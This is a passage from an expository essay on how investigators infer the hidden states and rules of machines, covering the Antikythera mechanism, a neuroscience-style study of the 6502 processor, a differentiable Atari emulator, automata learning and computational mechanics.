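The Moon moves through the zodiac fastest when it is nearest the Earth and slowest when it is furthest away. Greek astronomers of the second century BC reproduced this variation by combining circular motions, in a theory usually credited to Hipparchos. The mechanism implements this theory with four small gears. They puzzled Freeth for months because they all seemed to have 50 teeth, and a chain of equal gears should transmit motion unchanged.

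Two of the four gears are stacked with their centres about 1.1 mm apart. A pin on the lower gear, 9.6 mm from that gear's centre, fits into a slot in the upper gear and turns it. The upper gear's speed depends on how far the pin is from the upper gear's own centre. When the pin is closest, at 9.6 − 1.1 = 8.5 mm, the upper gear turns 9.6/8.5 ≈ 1.13 times as fast as the lower one. Half a turn later, the pin is 10.7 mm away and the upper gear turns only about 0.90 times as fast. Both gears complete a full turn in the same time, but during the turn the upper gear gets up to 6.5 degrees ahead of or behind the lower one. Ptolemy's reports of Hipparchos's work imply 5.9 or 4.5 degrees. Freeth and colleagues think the difference is probably within the error of measuring such worn axles.

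Wright had noticed the pin and slot earlier but rejected the idea that they modelled the Moon. The place in the zodiac where the Moon moves fastest goes all the way round in about nine years, so the makers mounted the pin and slot on the 223-tooth gear, which turns at that rate. The Moon circles the zodiac 254/19 times a year. It returns to its nearest point to Earth 239 times in 223 lunar months, which is 56,165/4,237 times a year. The gear's rate is the difference, 477/4,237, or 0.112579655 turns a year.

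Freeth found that the large gear turned slightly too fast if a lost gear in the chain had 27 teeth, and slightly too slowly if it had 26. He tried 26½ and got the right answer to nine decimal places. No gear can have half a tooth, but 26½ is half of 53, and Wright had estimated 53 teeth for another gear. With 53 teeth on that gear and 27 on the lost one, the rate is exactly right. Freeth concluded that this couldn't be a coincidence.

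The nine decimal places exaggerate the case, because both numbers are fractions with small whole-number ingredients and would agree either exactly or not at all. If the surviving gear has $L$ teeth and the lost one has $M$, the large gear turns

$$\frac{64}{38}\times\frac{L}{96}\times\frac{M}{223}=\frac{LM}{12{,}711}$$

times a year. The cycles require $LM = 1{,}431$. Since $M$ is free, the coincidence is only that 1,431 is a multiple of 53, and a number picked at random would be one about once in 53 times. That is still useful evidence, and the case for the lunar mechanism doesn't rest on it alone, since the pin and slot are visible in the scans.

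### The missing planets

Researchers agree on most of the machinery for the Sun, the Moon and eclipses, but they agree less about the planets. In *The Cosmos in the Antikythera Mechanism*, Freeth and Jones (2012) read a passage of the back-cover inscription as describing all five known planets, shown by little spheres on the front. The main wheel also has bearings and broken pillars that must have supported something. But at most one of the gears that drove the planets survives.

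In 2012, Freeth and Jones designed gearing to fit this evidence, with only two gears each for Mercury and Venus, and called the case for it compelling. In 2016, researchers reported two numbers in the front-cover inscription, 462 in the passage on Venus and 442 in the passage on Saturn. These pointed to cycles more accurate than that gearing could reproduce. In the Venus cycle, the planet returns to the same position relative to the Sun 289 times in 462 years. The Babylonians had a similar cycle of 720 returns in 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime, so it would have needed a gear with 1,151 teeth. Both 289 and 462 break down into small factors, so smaller gears can reproduce the cycle.

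Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*, redesigned the display around these cycles. Their chain for Venus multiplies out to

$$\frac{51}{44}\times\frac{34}{63}=\frac{289}{462}.$$

The 63-tooth gear is the only one in the chain that survives, so the team had to supply the others. It is also the one gear left unplaced in the 2006 diagram, and its attached disk is the right size to carry a pin for Venus. For Mercury, Mars and Jupiter, the team had to work out the cycles as well, since those parts of the inscription are unreadable. They chose cycles that were accurate, had small factors and let several planets share gears.

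The team wrote that the evidence left surprisingly few options, but the proposed display had changed since 2012. Freeth and Jones had argued then that concentric rings for the planets would not work, because the Sun's ring would have to sit next to the Moon's, in the wrong order. The 2021 model uses rings and avoids this problem by giving the Moon-phase device a separate solar input. It also includes a pointer for the places where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, though the team say there is no direct physical evidence for this pointer. They don't claim that the model is a replica. In *The Antikythera Mechanism and the Public Face of Greek Science*, Jones estimated that researchers know about three-quarters of what happened when someone turned the crank and can make a good guess at the rest.

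### How many holes were under the calendar ring?

Even a surviving part can be hard to interpret. A movable ring on the front carries the Egyptian names of the months. The Egyptian year had 365 days, so the user would have needed to shift the ring by one day every four years. A circle of holes underneath held the ring in position. If so, there should be 365 holes, and in 2006 Freeth and colleagues estimated from the spacing that there were 365, with a possible range of 363 to 365.

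Only part of the circle is left, in eight pieces. In *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, Woan and Bayley (2024) reanalysed the positions of 79 holes that Budiselic and colleagues had measured from X-rays. They assumed that the holes were originally evenly spaced on a circle and that each piece had since shifted and rotated a little. They estimated the errors around the circle separately from the errors towards or away from its centre. The errors around it were more than four times as large, perhaps because the maker punched the holes along a scribed line. They estimated that the full circle had 355.2 holes, give or take 1.4, or 354.1 when they left out holes next to cracks. A count of 354 would suit a year of twelve lunar months.

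On these figures, 365 is about seven standard deviations too high. Even someone who had been almost certain of 365 would have to change their mind, unless they rejected one of the assumptions. They could do so, because Woan and Bayley acknowledge that the ring may have unidentified breaks, and Freeth and Jones had earlier described the hole spacing as uneven. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) keeps 365 holes and adds a dial to remind users to move the ring, because people operating modern models kept forgetting. *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front dial parts* (2025) also keeps 365, and proposes dividing the zodiac ring into 365 days instead of 360 degrees. The measurements favour about 355 holes, but they don't explain why a ring with Egyptian month names would have that many.

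The device also may not have run properly. *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism* (2025) describes a simulation based on gear errors that Edmunds measured. Its results indicate that the gears would probably have jammed before the Sun pointer had moved through 120 days. Ancient Origins' *30 Surviving Gears Show the Antikythera Mechanism Was an Ancient Analog Computer* suggests that corrosion may have exaggerated the errors. But a machine that jams after four months can't complete a 19-year cycle, so tooth counts that fit the cycle are strictly evidence about the device's design, not about whether it worked.

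### A world the investigators already knew

The investigators succeeded largely because they already knew what the mechanism was about. They had the Moon's periods from modern astronomy, the Saros from Babylonian records and Hipparchos's theory from Ptolemy, and they could read Greek. They used each of these to turn an odd feature of the bronze into something they could test. Someone without this knowledge, like the finders of the ring box, could have counted the same teeth and worked out the same ratios, but would have had no reason to care about 254/19.

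The world inside the mechanism is also unusually simple. All its pointers depend on one quantity, the angle of the crank, which stands for the date. The Sun and Moon on the dials do not affect each other, so this world barely meets the loose description given earlier. It contains no agents. The date alone fixes where Mars goes next, for example, so Mars is no more an agent than the storm in a weather simulation. This is true even though, if the 2021 reconstruction is right, Mars would sometimes have stopped and gone backwards on the front display, and people in antiquity often took such movements as omens.

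## What did scientists learn from analysing a chip while it ran video games?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip, to see whether the results would lead them towards the explanation that engineering students learn. They could record and change every transistor, but they set aside what they knew about the chip's design. The researchers who worked out the Antikythera mechanism were in nearly the opposite position, because their machine was broken but they knew a great deal about the sky it showed.

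The chip was the MOS 6502, an 8-bit processor. It and a nearly identical version, the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Computer System. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes the few bytes stored in its own *registers* or reads or writes data outside the chip. A part called the arithmetic logic unit carries out instructions to add two numbers. Jonas and Kording thought a satisfying account of the chip would identify parts like these and explain how transistors make them up.

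### From silicon to registers

Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip because the Visual6502 team had already copied its circuit from the silicon. The team dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the bare silicon through a microscope in 72 tiles, and traced the layers partly with software and partly by hand. This gave them a *netlist*, which lists every component and what it connects to. It contained 3,510 transistors and another 1,018 of a different kind, which keep a wire at high voltage unless something pulls it low. The photographs did not capture the layer that distinguishes this second kind, so the team inferred them from the rest of the circuit. The copy was accurate enough to run commercial games.

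Modern chips have features too small to see with a light microscope. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers strip such a chip layer by layer with chemicals, plasma and polishing, and image each layer with an electron or ion beam. A speck of dust that scratches the surface can ruin the sample.

A netlist has no names or module boundaries, so engineers have to reconstruct that structure. They start with small patterns, such as the two transistors in series that form a NAND gate by pulling a wire low only when both are on. Next they group storage cells into words. If eight cells all load a new value on the same control signal, they probably hold one byte. Engineers then separate the registers that hold data from those that track what the chip is doing, and work out the transition rule for the second group. Finally, they compare the remaining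 blocks with known circuits such as adders, which is hard because the inputs aren't labelled. A circuit that adds two bytes has at least 16 inputs, which can be matched to those of a textbook adder in about 21 trillion ways, so researchers have developed templates to avoid trying them all.

Fyrbiak and colleagues think this process always succeeds given enough resources, and that the open question is how long it takes. Jonas and Kording started from the same kind of netlist and also had complete recordings of the chip in operation.

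### What each method found

The simulation ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Before using any recordings, Jonas and Kording took an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections and applied it to the part of the chip around three registers. It found several apparent types of transistor, including one that stored values between ticks of the clock, two that mostly inverted signals, and one that controlled when the registers could use an internal data line. The transistors analysed are all physically the same, so the types reflect their positions in the circuit. Jonas and Kording called the results superficially impressive, which seems a little harsh, since storage cells and inverters are among the first things an engineer would want to find. But they could say what each group did only because they already knew the chip.

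The best-known result came from lesions. In neuroscience, a lesion is damage to one part of a brain, which researchers use to find out what that part is needed for. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. It stopped two games for another 200 and only one game for 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors belong to circuits such as adders that any program can use, and one that mattered for a single game here could matter for others that nobody tested, so the last group doesn't show that the chip has transistors specific to *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*.

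The 1,565 transistors that made no difference are also hard to interpret. They could include transistors that were already on whenever they mattered, and ones the game needed only after the first frame. The result depends heavily on the choice of test, as the ring box shows. If someone forced the lower bit of its counter to stay at 1, the forager would still reach the food every time. In a test of whether the forager arrives, that bit would seem unnecessary, even though it affects where the food goes next.

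Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by its *tuning curve*, which shows how often it fires for each value of a variable, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted the transistors' spike rates in *Space Invaders* against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they presented helped set it directly. The curves probably arose because both the screen and the processor's activity change as the game moves through its stages.

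The researchers then looked at transistors in groups. In a sample of 64, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, as they would be if the transistors acted independently, but the number that switched together did not follow the pattern that independence predicts. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and taken it as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip shows it even though its transistors interact in very simple ways, so researchers can learn little from these statistics alone about what the coordination is for.

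Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced signals that looked like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms, which were by-products of the operations the chip repeated. The strength of the signal at different frequencies roughly followed a power law. Researchers often take this as a sign that a system has brought itself to a tipping point, but that explanation is implausible for a 6502.

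Jonas and Kording used the same regional signals to test for *Granger causality*. One signal Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other's future, beyond what the other's own past predicts. The test correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also wrongly showed the two parts of the decoder influencing each other in *Donkey Kong*, though they work independently, and no influence from the accumulator on the registers in *Pitfall*, though there obviously is one. Nobody could have told which results were right without checking them against the chip's design.

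The last method described the activity of all 3,510 transistors using six shared signals. It approximates the table of recordings $X$ as a product $WH$, where $H$ contains the signals over time and $W$ contains how much each transistor follows each signal, with no negative numbers in either. Two of the signals matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. These are real and important parts of the design. But Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they identified them by comparison with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, which people who found a sealed device would not have.

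### Where was the game?

Even a perfect account of the processor would have left out *Donkey Kong*, because the game was stored elsewhere. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, describe how the console divides the work. The cartridge holds the program, which contains the game's rules. A separate chip has 128 bytes of memory (some cartridges added more), where the program keeps the variables that change during play, such as positions and scores. Another chip draws the picture line by line as the processor feeds it values, and never stores a whole screen. The processor applies the rules to the variables, but its wiring is the same whichever cartridge is inserted.

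In the terms used for the ring box, those 128 bytes hold most of the state of the game's world, and the program and processor together determine its transition rule. The memory has 1,024 bits, compared with the ring box's eight, so it has about $10^{308}$ possible states.

Recordings of the processor could still have led someone to the game. An investigator could log the shared address and data lines, which carry everything the processor reads or writes, and sort the addresses by how they behave. Some always return the same value, so they probably contain the program. Others return whatever the processor last wrote there, so they are memory. The rest, which change by themselves or never return what was written, belong to timers, joysticks and the display. The investigator could then reconstruct the contents of all 128 bytes of memory at each moment and change one byte at a time to find out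 what each represents, much as researchers now edit the internal state of neural networks.

To do any of this, she would need to know when the processor was reading and when it was writing, and the factorisation found the signal that shows this. Jonas and Kording were right that the signal explains little about how the processor computes. But it would be a very good lead for someone looking for a simulated world, provided she already had the idea of a memory with addresses.

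### Was the test fair?

The study covered very little of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, and nobody played. Their simulator ran 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the real chip ran more than a million, and the joystick hardware had not yet been reconstructed. The study therefore couldn't show how any variable responds to a player. They also didn't run programs of their own, because experimenters can't load a program into an animal. They acknowledged that lesions would have been much easier to interpret if the chip had done only additions. Leaving this out is reasonable in a test of neuroscience, but someone with an unknown computer may well be able to choose what it runs, and would benefit from doing so.

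A more general objection is that chips differ from brains, whose neurons are noisy, vary enormously in type, and have far more inputs than transistors do. Jonas and Kording agreed that people should be wary of generalising from chips to brains, but most of these differences make the chip easier to analyse, and they saw little reason to expect the same methods to do better on brains. Brains may be easier in at least one way, though. A general-purpose processor uses the same adder for every game, so it is an unusually bad place to look for parts with specialised roles. Brain areas may be more specialised, although Jonas and Kording suspected that this impression is partly an illusion.

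In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) argued that the lesion study failed partly because it damaged one part at a time. They studied a network of 19 artificial neurons that averaged 337 points at *Space Invaders*, compared with 148 for random play. Deleting one unit along with all 11 of its connections barely affected the score, but cutting only the loop from that unit back to itself did more damage than any other single cut. The unit was the output for "do nothing". An input activated it, and the loop suppressed it. Without the loop, the unit overrode the other outputs and the agent froze. When the experimenters also cut the input, the agent played normally again.

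To take account of such combinations, Fakhar and Hilgetag used *Shapley values*. A part's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when the parts are added back in every possible order. Give normal play a score of 1 and freezing a score of 0, and consider only the loop and the input:

- Adding the loop first changes nothing (1 to 1). Adding it after the input restores play (0 to 1). Its value is $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$.
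- Adding the input first freezes the agent (1 to 0). Adding it after the loop changes nothing (1 to 1). Its value is $(-1+0)/2 = -0.5$.

Cutting only the input would have made it look irrelevant, but its Shapley value shows that it can do harm. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the values to decide where to look, but as they said, the values don't show what the parts compute. They found that out by studying the activity of the few units that stood out. The method also requires many runs. On the 6502, testing just the pairs of transistors would take more than six million runs per game, and a better ranking of transistors still wouldn't identify an adder.

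Kording returned to the chip to test methods for finding causes. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) altered transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. They needed this experiment because the netlist shows which transistors are connected but not which way the influence runs. The influence also varied over time, with one transistor affecting many others at one moment and hardly any at another.

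They used these results to train a neural network to recognise cause and effect from ordinary recordings, then tested it on the half of the chip it hadn't seen. Its average precision, a score that reaches 1 only if every real cause ranks above every false one, was 0.48. Correlation and Granger causality each scored 0.13. The network did about as well on *Pitfall* and *Space Invaders*, although it had trained only on *Donkey Kong*. So the recordings contained much more information about causes than the standard methods had extracted. But someone with an unknown machine would have to run thousands of interventions on it, or on one like it, to get the training data. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) now lists the chip among the datasets for testing such methods, a use Jonas and Kording had hoped for.

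Other critics blame a lack of theory. Three years before the chip study, Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) imagined neuroscientists coming across a computer. They measure its heat and voltages, and one of them studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the video card is necessary for video. They end up with a detailed map of which parts are active when, but no idea how to build a computer. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes the same criticism of the chip study and says that people who study AI systems with attention maps and probes are repeating the mistake. The success of hardware engineers supports this view. They can identify registers and adders in a netlist largely because they know what these components look like. Jonas and Kording also thought that better theories would have been the most obvious help, since anyone who knows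 that a processor has adders can search for them.

In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argued more radically that cognitive scientists shouldn't try to reverse engineer the mind at all. They compare two historical cases. Europeans who wanted to copy Chinese porcelain could check their progress by comparing materials, because anything with all the relevant properties of porcelain is porcelain. Soviet-bloc engineers who copied IBM's System/360 computers needed a machine that ran the same programs and gave the same outputs, even if its circuits were completely different. They managed it within a few years, with help from licences, espionage and documents about IBM's design. Guest and colleagues conclude that similar activity is poor evidence that two systems compute the same thing. Two identical laptops can show unrelated pictures, and two very different computers can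 play the same video. Guest and colleagues add that nobody designed the brain, so there are no design documents to consult.

The chip study supports their point about similarity, since the 6502 produced brain-like rhythms without working like a brain. It also counts against a view they criticise, that being able to build something is enough to understand it. The simulated chip reproduced the games, but anyone could run it without knowing what a single transistor was for. Their point about design applies less to the chip, because people built it. Finding a simulated world requires more than matching outputs, which was enough for the Soviet-bloc engineers.

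### A console with gradients

Many methods for explaining neural networks use *gradients*, which measure how much an output would change if each input changed slightly. These methods don't work on an ordinary chip simulation, because bits can't change slightly. In June 2026, Maier and colleagues published two software versions of the Atari console that do provide gradients. In all 64 games they checked, both versions matched an established emulator in every byte of the 128-byte memory and every pixel on the screen. The comparison covered only the first 30 frames of memory and 60 frames of picture after each game's start-up, or about a second of play at most, so it could have missed errors that take longer to appear.

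Reading from memory is the easiest step to make compatible with gradients. Suppose three bytes contain 5, 9 and 2, and the program reads the second. The software calculates $0\times5 + 1\times9 + 0\times2 = 9$. This gives the right answer, with a gradient of 1 for the second byte and 0 for the others.

A branch, where the program either jumps or carries on depending on one bit, is harder. Let $z$ be 1 if the program should jump and $-1$ if it shouldn't, and let $\delta$ be the length of the jump. The software calculates a smooth version of the decision,

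$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha z}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharp the switch is. With $\alpha = 6$, $z = 1$ and a jump of 20 places, the smooth version would move the program 19.95 places. The software discards that number and jumps exactly 20, but when it calculates gradients it uses the slope of the smooth version, $\alpha g(1-g)\delta \approx 0.30$. Researchers call this a *straight-through estimator*. The game therefore runs exactly as it should at any setting of $\alpha$, while the gradients are those of a substitute and depend on how the programmers chose it.

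Maier and colleagues used the gradients to measure how the joystick affects the screen in *Space Invaders*. At first the gradient was zero everywhere, which is wrong because the joystick moves the player's cannon. The gradient was lost at the step that sets the cannon's position, which is a whole number of columns. When they replaced this step with one that blends neighbouring positions, the gradient appeared only at the edges of the cannon. It had opposite signs for left and right and was zero for up and down.

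This was a single qualitative demonstration. Maier and colleagues did not compare explanation methods or study an agent that had learned to play, and they say the console is not yet a benchmark. They could repair the gradient because they knew where it had been lost. In an unfamiliar machine, a gradient lost in this way looks the same as no connection, so an investigator would do better to push the joystick and see what moves.

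## What can experiments on a sealed machine establish about its states and rules?

Someone who pushes a joystick and watches what moves is treating a machine as a sealed box with inputs and outputs. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what experiments of this kind can and cannot reveal about a machine with finitely many states. A small example shows most of the difficulty. Vaandrager (2017), in *Model Learning*, uses a machine with two buttons, *a* and *b*, and three states, which are easiest to think of as levels:

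| Level | Press *a* | Press *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | Output A, stay at 0 | Output B, go to 1 |
| 1 | Output A, go to 0 | Output B, go to 2 |
| 2 | Output C, go to 1 | Output B, stay at 2 |

Suppose someone finds this machine at an unknown level. If she knows it is at one of two particular levels, she can always find out which. Pressing *a* distinguishes level 2 from the others, and pressing *b* then *a* distinguishes level 0 from level 1. But if it could be at any of the three, no sequence of presses is certain to reveal where it started. If she presses *a* first, the machine outputs A and ends at level 0 whether it started at level 0 or level 1, so she can't find out which from later presses. If she presses *b* first, it outputs B from every level and ends at level 2 whether it started at level 1 or level 2, so she can't distinguish those two afterward.

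Moore proved that such machines exist. The remedy is to have several copies in the same state, or a way to reset the machine to that state. He also proved that experiments can't fully identify a machine, however many copies are available. Some other machine would have given the same results in every experiment done so far but would behave differently in one nobody has tried. To identify the machine, an investigator therefore has to assume something, usually a maximum number of states.

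### When two histories count as one state

An outsider sees only histories, meaning sequences of presses and the outputs that followed, not the machine's levels. As far as she can ever tell, two histories lead to the same state if every further sequence of presses produces the same outputs after both. In the three-level machine, pressing *a* once, pressing *b* then *a*, and pressing nothing all lead to level 0.

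John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that sorting histories in this way gives exactly the states of the smallest machine with the observed behaviour. If the sorting produces infinitely many classes, no finite machine has that behaviour. Procedures for shrinking a known machine by merging its equivalent states are slightly older. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) traces them to David Huffman in 1954 and Moore in 1956.

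In this sense, two pasts leave a machine in different states only if the difference between them can still affect an output. Experiments from outside can therefore miss a simulated world. If a device simulated an ocean that never affected an output, the states and rules inferred from those experiments would not include the ocean.

### Learning the three-level machine

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an efficient method for finding the smallest machine. It uses two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner enters a sequence from the starting state and observes the machine's output. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine and receives either confirmation that it is correct or a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the two machines differ.

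The learner keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each test. Each entry is the last output the machine gives when the learner enters the history and then the test. For Vaandrager's machine, the learner starts with the empty history, the histories *a* and *b*, and the tests *a* and *b*. All three rows are A, B, so the learner proposes a machine with one state that always outputs A for *a* and B for *b*.

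The reply is the counterexample *bba*. The proposed machine ends with A, but the real one has climbed to level 2 and ends with C. The learner adds *b*, *bb* and *bba* to the table as histories, along with every extension of them by one press. The empty history and *b* still have identical rows, but if the learner extends both by another *b*, the rows differ, because *bb* reads C, B. A table with this fault is not *consistent*, and the two histories can't belong to the same state. The sequence that exposed the difference was *b* followed by the test *a*, so *ba* becomes a new test:

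| History | *a* | *b* | *ba* | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | A | B | A | 0 |
| *b* | A | B | C | 1 |
| *bb* | C | B | C | 2 |
| *bba* | A | B | C | 1 |
| *a* | A | B | A | 0 |
| *ba* | A | B | A | 0 |
| *bbb* | C | B | C | 2 |
| *bbaa* | A | B | A | 0 |
| *bbab* | C | B | C | 2 |

The last column is for the reader, since the learner doesn't know the levels. There are now three different rows, so the learner proposes three states. The table is also *closed*, which means that adding one press to any of the first four histories gives a row already found among those four. The learner can therefore work out the transitions. For example, pressing *a* after *b* gives the history *ba*, whose row matches the empty history's, so *a* leads from level 1 to level 0. This second proposal is correct. Filling the table took 23 different sequences of presses.

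The method scales well. It needs at most $n$ proposals to learn a machine with $n$ states, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state (D'Souza 2020, *Model Learning*). According to Kruger, in *How to handle long counterexamples*, the best algorithms of the past thirty years all need about $kn^2 + n\log m$ membership queries in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample.

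### The combination lock

An investigator studying an opaque object has no one to answer an equivalence query, so she has to try many input sequences and check whether the object's outputs ever differ from those of her proposed machine. The amount of testing needed can grow very quickly. The standard example, which goes back to Moore, is a combination lock.

One example is a lock with ten keys and a six-digit code. Each correct key advances it one stage, and a wrong key sends it back to the start. It shows "closed" until all six digits are in. The lock has seven states, but until someone enters the whole code, its outputs match those of a one-state machine that is always closed. There are a million possible codes, and each extra digit multiplies that number by ten. In general, if the proposal has $n$ states and the real machine may have $n'$, testing must in the worst case include every sequence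 of $n'-n$ inputs. With $k$ possible inputs at each step, there are $k^{\,n'-n}$ such sequences, which is $10^{7-1}$ for the lock.

The difficulty comes from reading only the output. If the investigator can see inside well enough to notice when a part moves, she can try the ten keys at each stage in turn and find the code in at most 60 tries. This is a strong reason to open an object when possible.

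Most machines people build are not locks, and learning from outside has worked on real products. Vaandrager describes a Lego robot that pressed the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The learned model had four states and revealed a security flaw, which was absent from a three-state model of the newer version. Other researchers learned models of bank cards from Dutch, German, Swedish and British issuers, using 855 to 1,696 queries per card, and each model had four to eight states. A study of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, found new flaws in three of nine implementations. One of the three, for Java, had an unexpected second route to exchanging data, which let an eavesdropper read and alter the data.

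These models are tiny, partly because the investigators simplified the inputs. A real protocol has an enormous number of possible messages, so for TLS the researchers wrote a translator by hand that reduced them to a few abstract inputs. Vaandrager put the practical limit at about 100 inputs. Writing a translator requires knowing which differences between messages matter, and anyone studying an unknown device would have to discover that first.

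### Causal states

An investigator who can only watch has no buttons, and the machine may be noisy as well. She can still ask when two histories are equivalent, but now she has to compare probabilities. A *causal state* is a class of histories that all predict the same future. In the definition that Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, use, two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state when

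$$P(\text{future} = x \mid h) = P(\text{future} = x \mid h') \quad\text{for every possible future } x.$$

The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the *ε-machine* of the process. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that it predicts as well as possible given the entire past, that no equally good predictor uses less memory, and that it is the only predictor with both properties. They measure the memory in bits by the *statistical complexity*, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of being in causal state $i$. Their proofs assume that readings come in separate steps, take discrete values, and have statistics that don't change over time.

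Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they use "causal" in the weakest mathematical sense, in which one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. An observer can find causal states without intervening on anything, so the ε-machine doesn't predict what an intervention would do.

The ring box's one known wire, for example, carries the parity of three hidden bits. Once the box has run for a while, the wire repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 for ever. An observer who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to read 1 or 0 first. If she reads 1, the next reading is still equally likely to be 1 or 0, because she can't tell which 1 of the pair she saw. After two readings she knows her place in the cycle and can predict every later reading with certainty.

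The process therefore has four recurrent causal states, one for each of the pairs 11, 10, 00 and 01, and a statistical complexity of two bits. It also has three transient causal states (nothing read, one 1, one 0), which occur only before she has read enough to tell which recurrent state the process is in. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes transient states as the computational effort needed to synchronise with the recurrent ones.

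To build an ε-machine from data, researchers group histories and split the groups where the data require it. Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, described an algorithm called CSSR that works in this way:

1. It starts by putting every history in one state, as if the readings were independent coin flips.
2. It looks further and further back, and splits a state when histories in it are followed by detectably different readings.
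3. It splits states again until each state and reading always lead to the same next state.

When the algorithm looks back one reading on the ring box's wire, it finds no split, so stopping there would make the wire look like a fair coin. When it looks back two readings, it finds two states, because the histories 11 and 10 are always followed by 0, and 00 and 01 by 1. But a 0 after 11 gives the history 10, while a 0 after 10 gives 00, which is in the other state. The third step therefore splits both states, giving the correct four.

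CSSR is reliable when the number of causal states is finite, and its running time grows only in proportion to the amount of data. It doesn't handle processes with inputs, although Shalizi expected that it could be adapted. This field, *computational mechanics*, originally dealt mostly with sequences of 0s and 1s. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) extends the estimation of causal states to more complicated data with kernel methods, a family of techniques for comparing probability distributions through samples.

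### The ring box, watched and set

An observer who reads all eight wires of the ring box learns more than she would from one wire, but what she can learn is limited because the box, left alone, settles within nine ticks into one of two loops of 32 states each. In each loop, the counter has the same value every time the forager reaches the food. Suppose the forager is on the food and the counter is at 0. The food jumps three cells clockwise, and the forager takes three ticks to catch up. The jump and the chase take four ticks in all, which brings the counter back to 0, and the same thing happens again. After eight such rounds the forager has moved 24 cells, three times round the ring, and the whole state repeats. If the counter is at 2 instead, the food jumps five cells clockwise, which is the same as three anticlockwise. The forager follows it anticlockwise for three ticks, and the counter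 returns to 2.

If the counter is at one of the other two values, 1 or 3, when the forager is on the food, it is at 2 by the next time the forager arrives, and the box stays in the anticlockwise loop from then on. When the forager is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells from the food, the counter is at 0, 3, 2 or 1 respectively in the clockwise loop, and at 2, 1, 0 or 3 in the anticlockwise loop. Within each loop, the distance determines the counter, so an observer doesn't need to remember the counter as well.

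Each loop visits 32 wire patterns in a fixed order, so the best predictor of a settled box is a clock with 32 positions. This clock has a statistical complexity of five bits, though the box holds eight. The observer could forecast every wire perfectly without suspecting that a forager existed. Both loops give a clock of the same shape, which doesn't show that the motion is clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) calls a process's ε-machine its effective theory and its equations of motion. That description seems too generous for the settled ring box, because the clock contains no rule for what would happen if somebody moved the food.

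To find that rule, the investigator has to put the box into states it doesn't reach by itself. If she can set the wires, she can get the complete transition table by running the box for one tick from each of the 256 patterns. She can then use the table to work out both loops, the paths that lead into them, and the 48 patterns that never follow any other pattern. She can also use it to predict the effect of every intervention on the wires.

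What she finds depends both on what she may set and on what she may read. Suppose she could start the box in any state but could read only the one known wire. That wire depends on the gap between forager and food and on the counter, never on where the two are on the ring. By the test of Myhill and Nerode, the 256 states fall into only 14 classes, and six readings are enough to identify the class. These are the sizes of the smallest adequate model in each case:

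| | Read the one known wire | Read all eight wires |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the settled box | 4 states | 32 states |
| Start it in any state | 14 states | 256 states |

Even the largest of these models has no part labelled as a ring, food or a forager. Identifying objects in a model is a separate problem with its own methods.

### When does good prediction reveal the state?

The four-state model of the wire makes perfect predictions but gets almost everything else about the box wrong. *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) works out when this can happen. It defines a state as the full list of results that a system would give for a fixed set of possible measurements, so two conditions with the same results count as one state. This is close to Nerode's idea, but with measurements in place of sequences of presses.

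In their setting, a learner takes some measurements, compresses them into an internal summary, and uses the summary to predict the answers to certain target questions. Let $L$ be the worst error that remains when it predicts as well as the summary allows. Let $R$ be the worst error that remains when someone uses the same summary to reconstruct *all* the answers. Let $\omega(r)$ be the greatest difference between any two states whose answers to the target questions are within $r$ of each other. Then

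$$L \le R \le \omega(2L).$$

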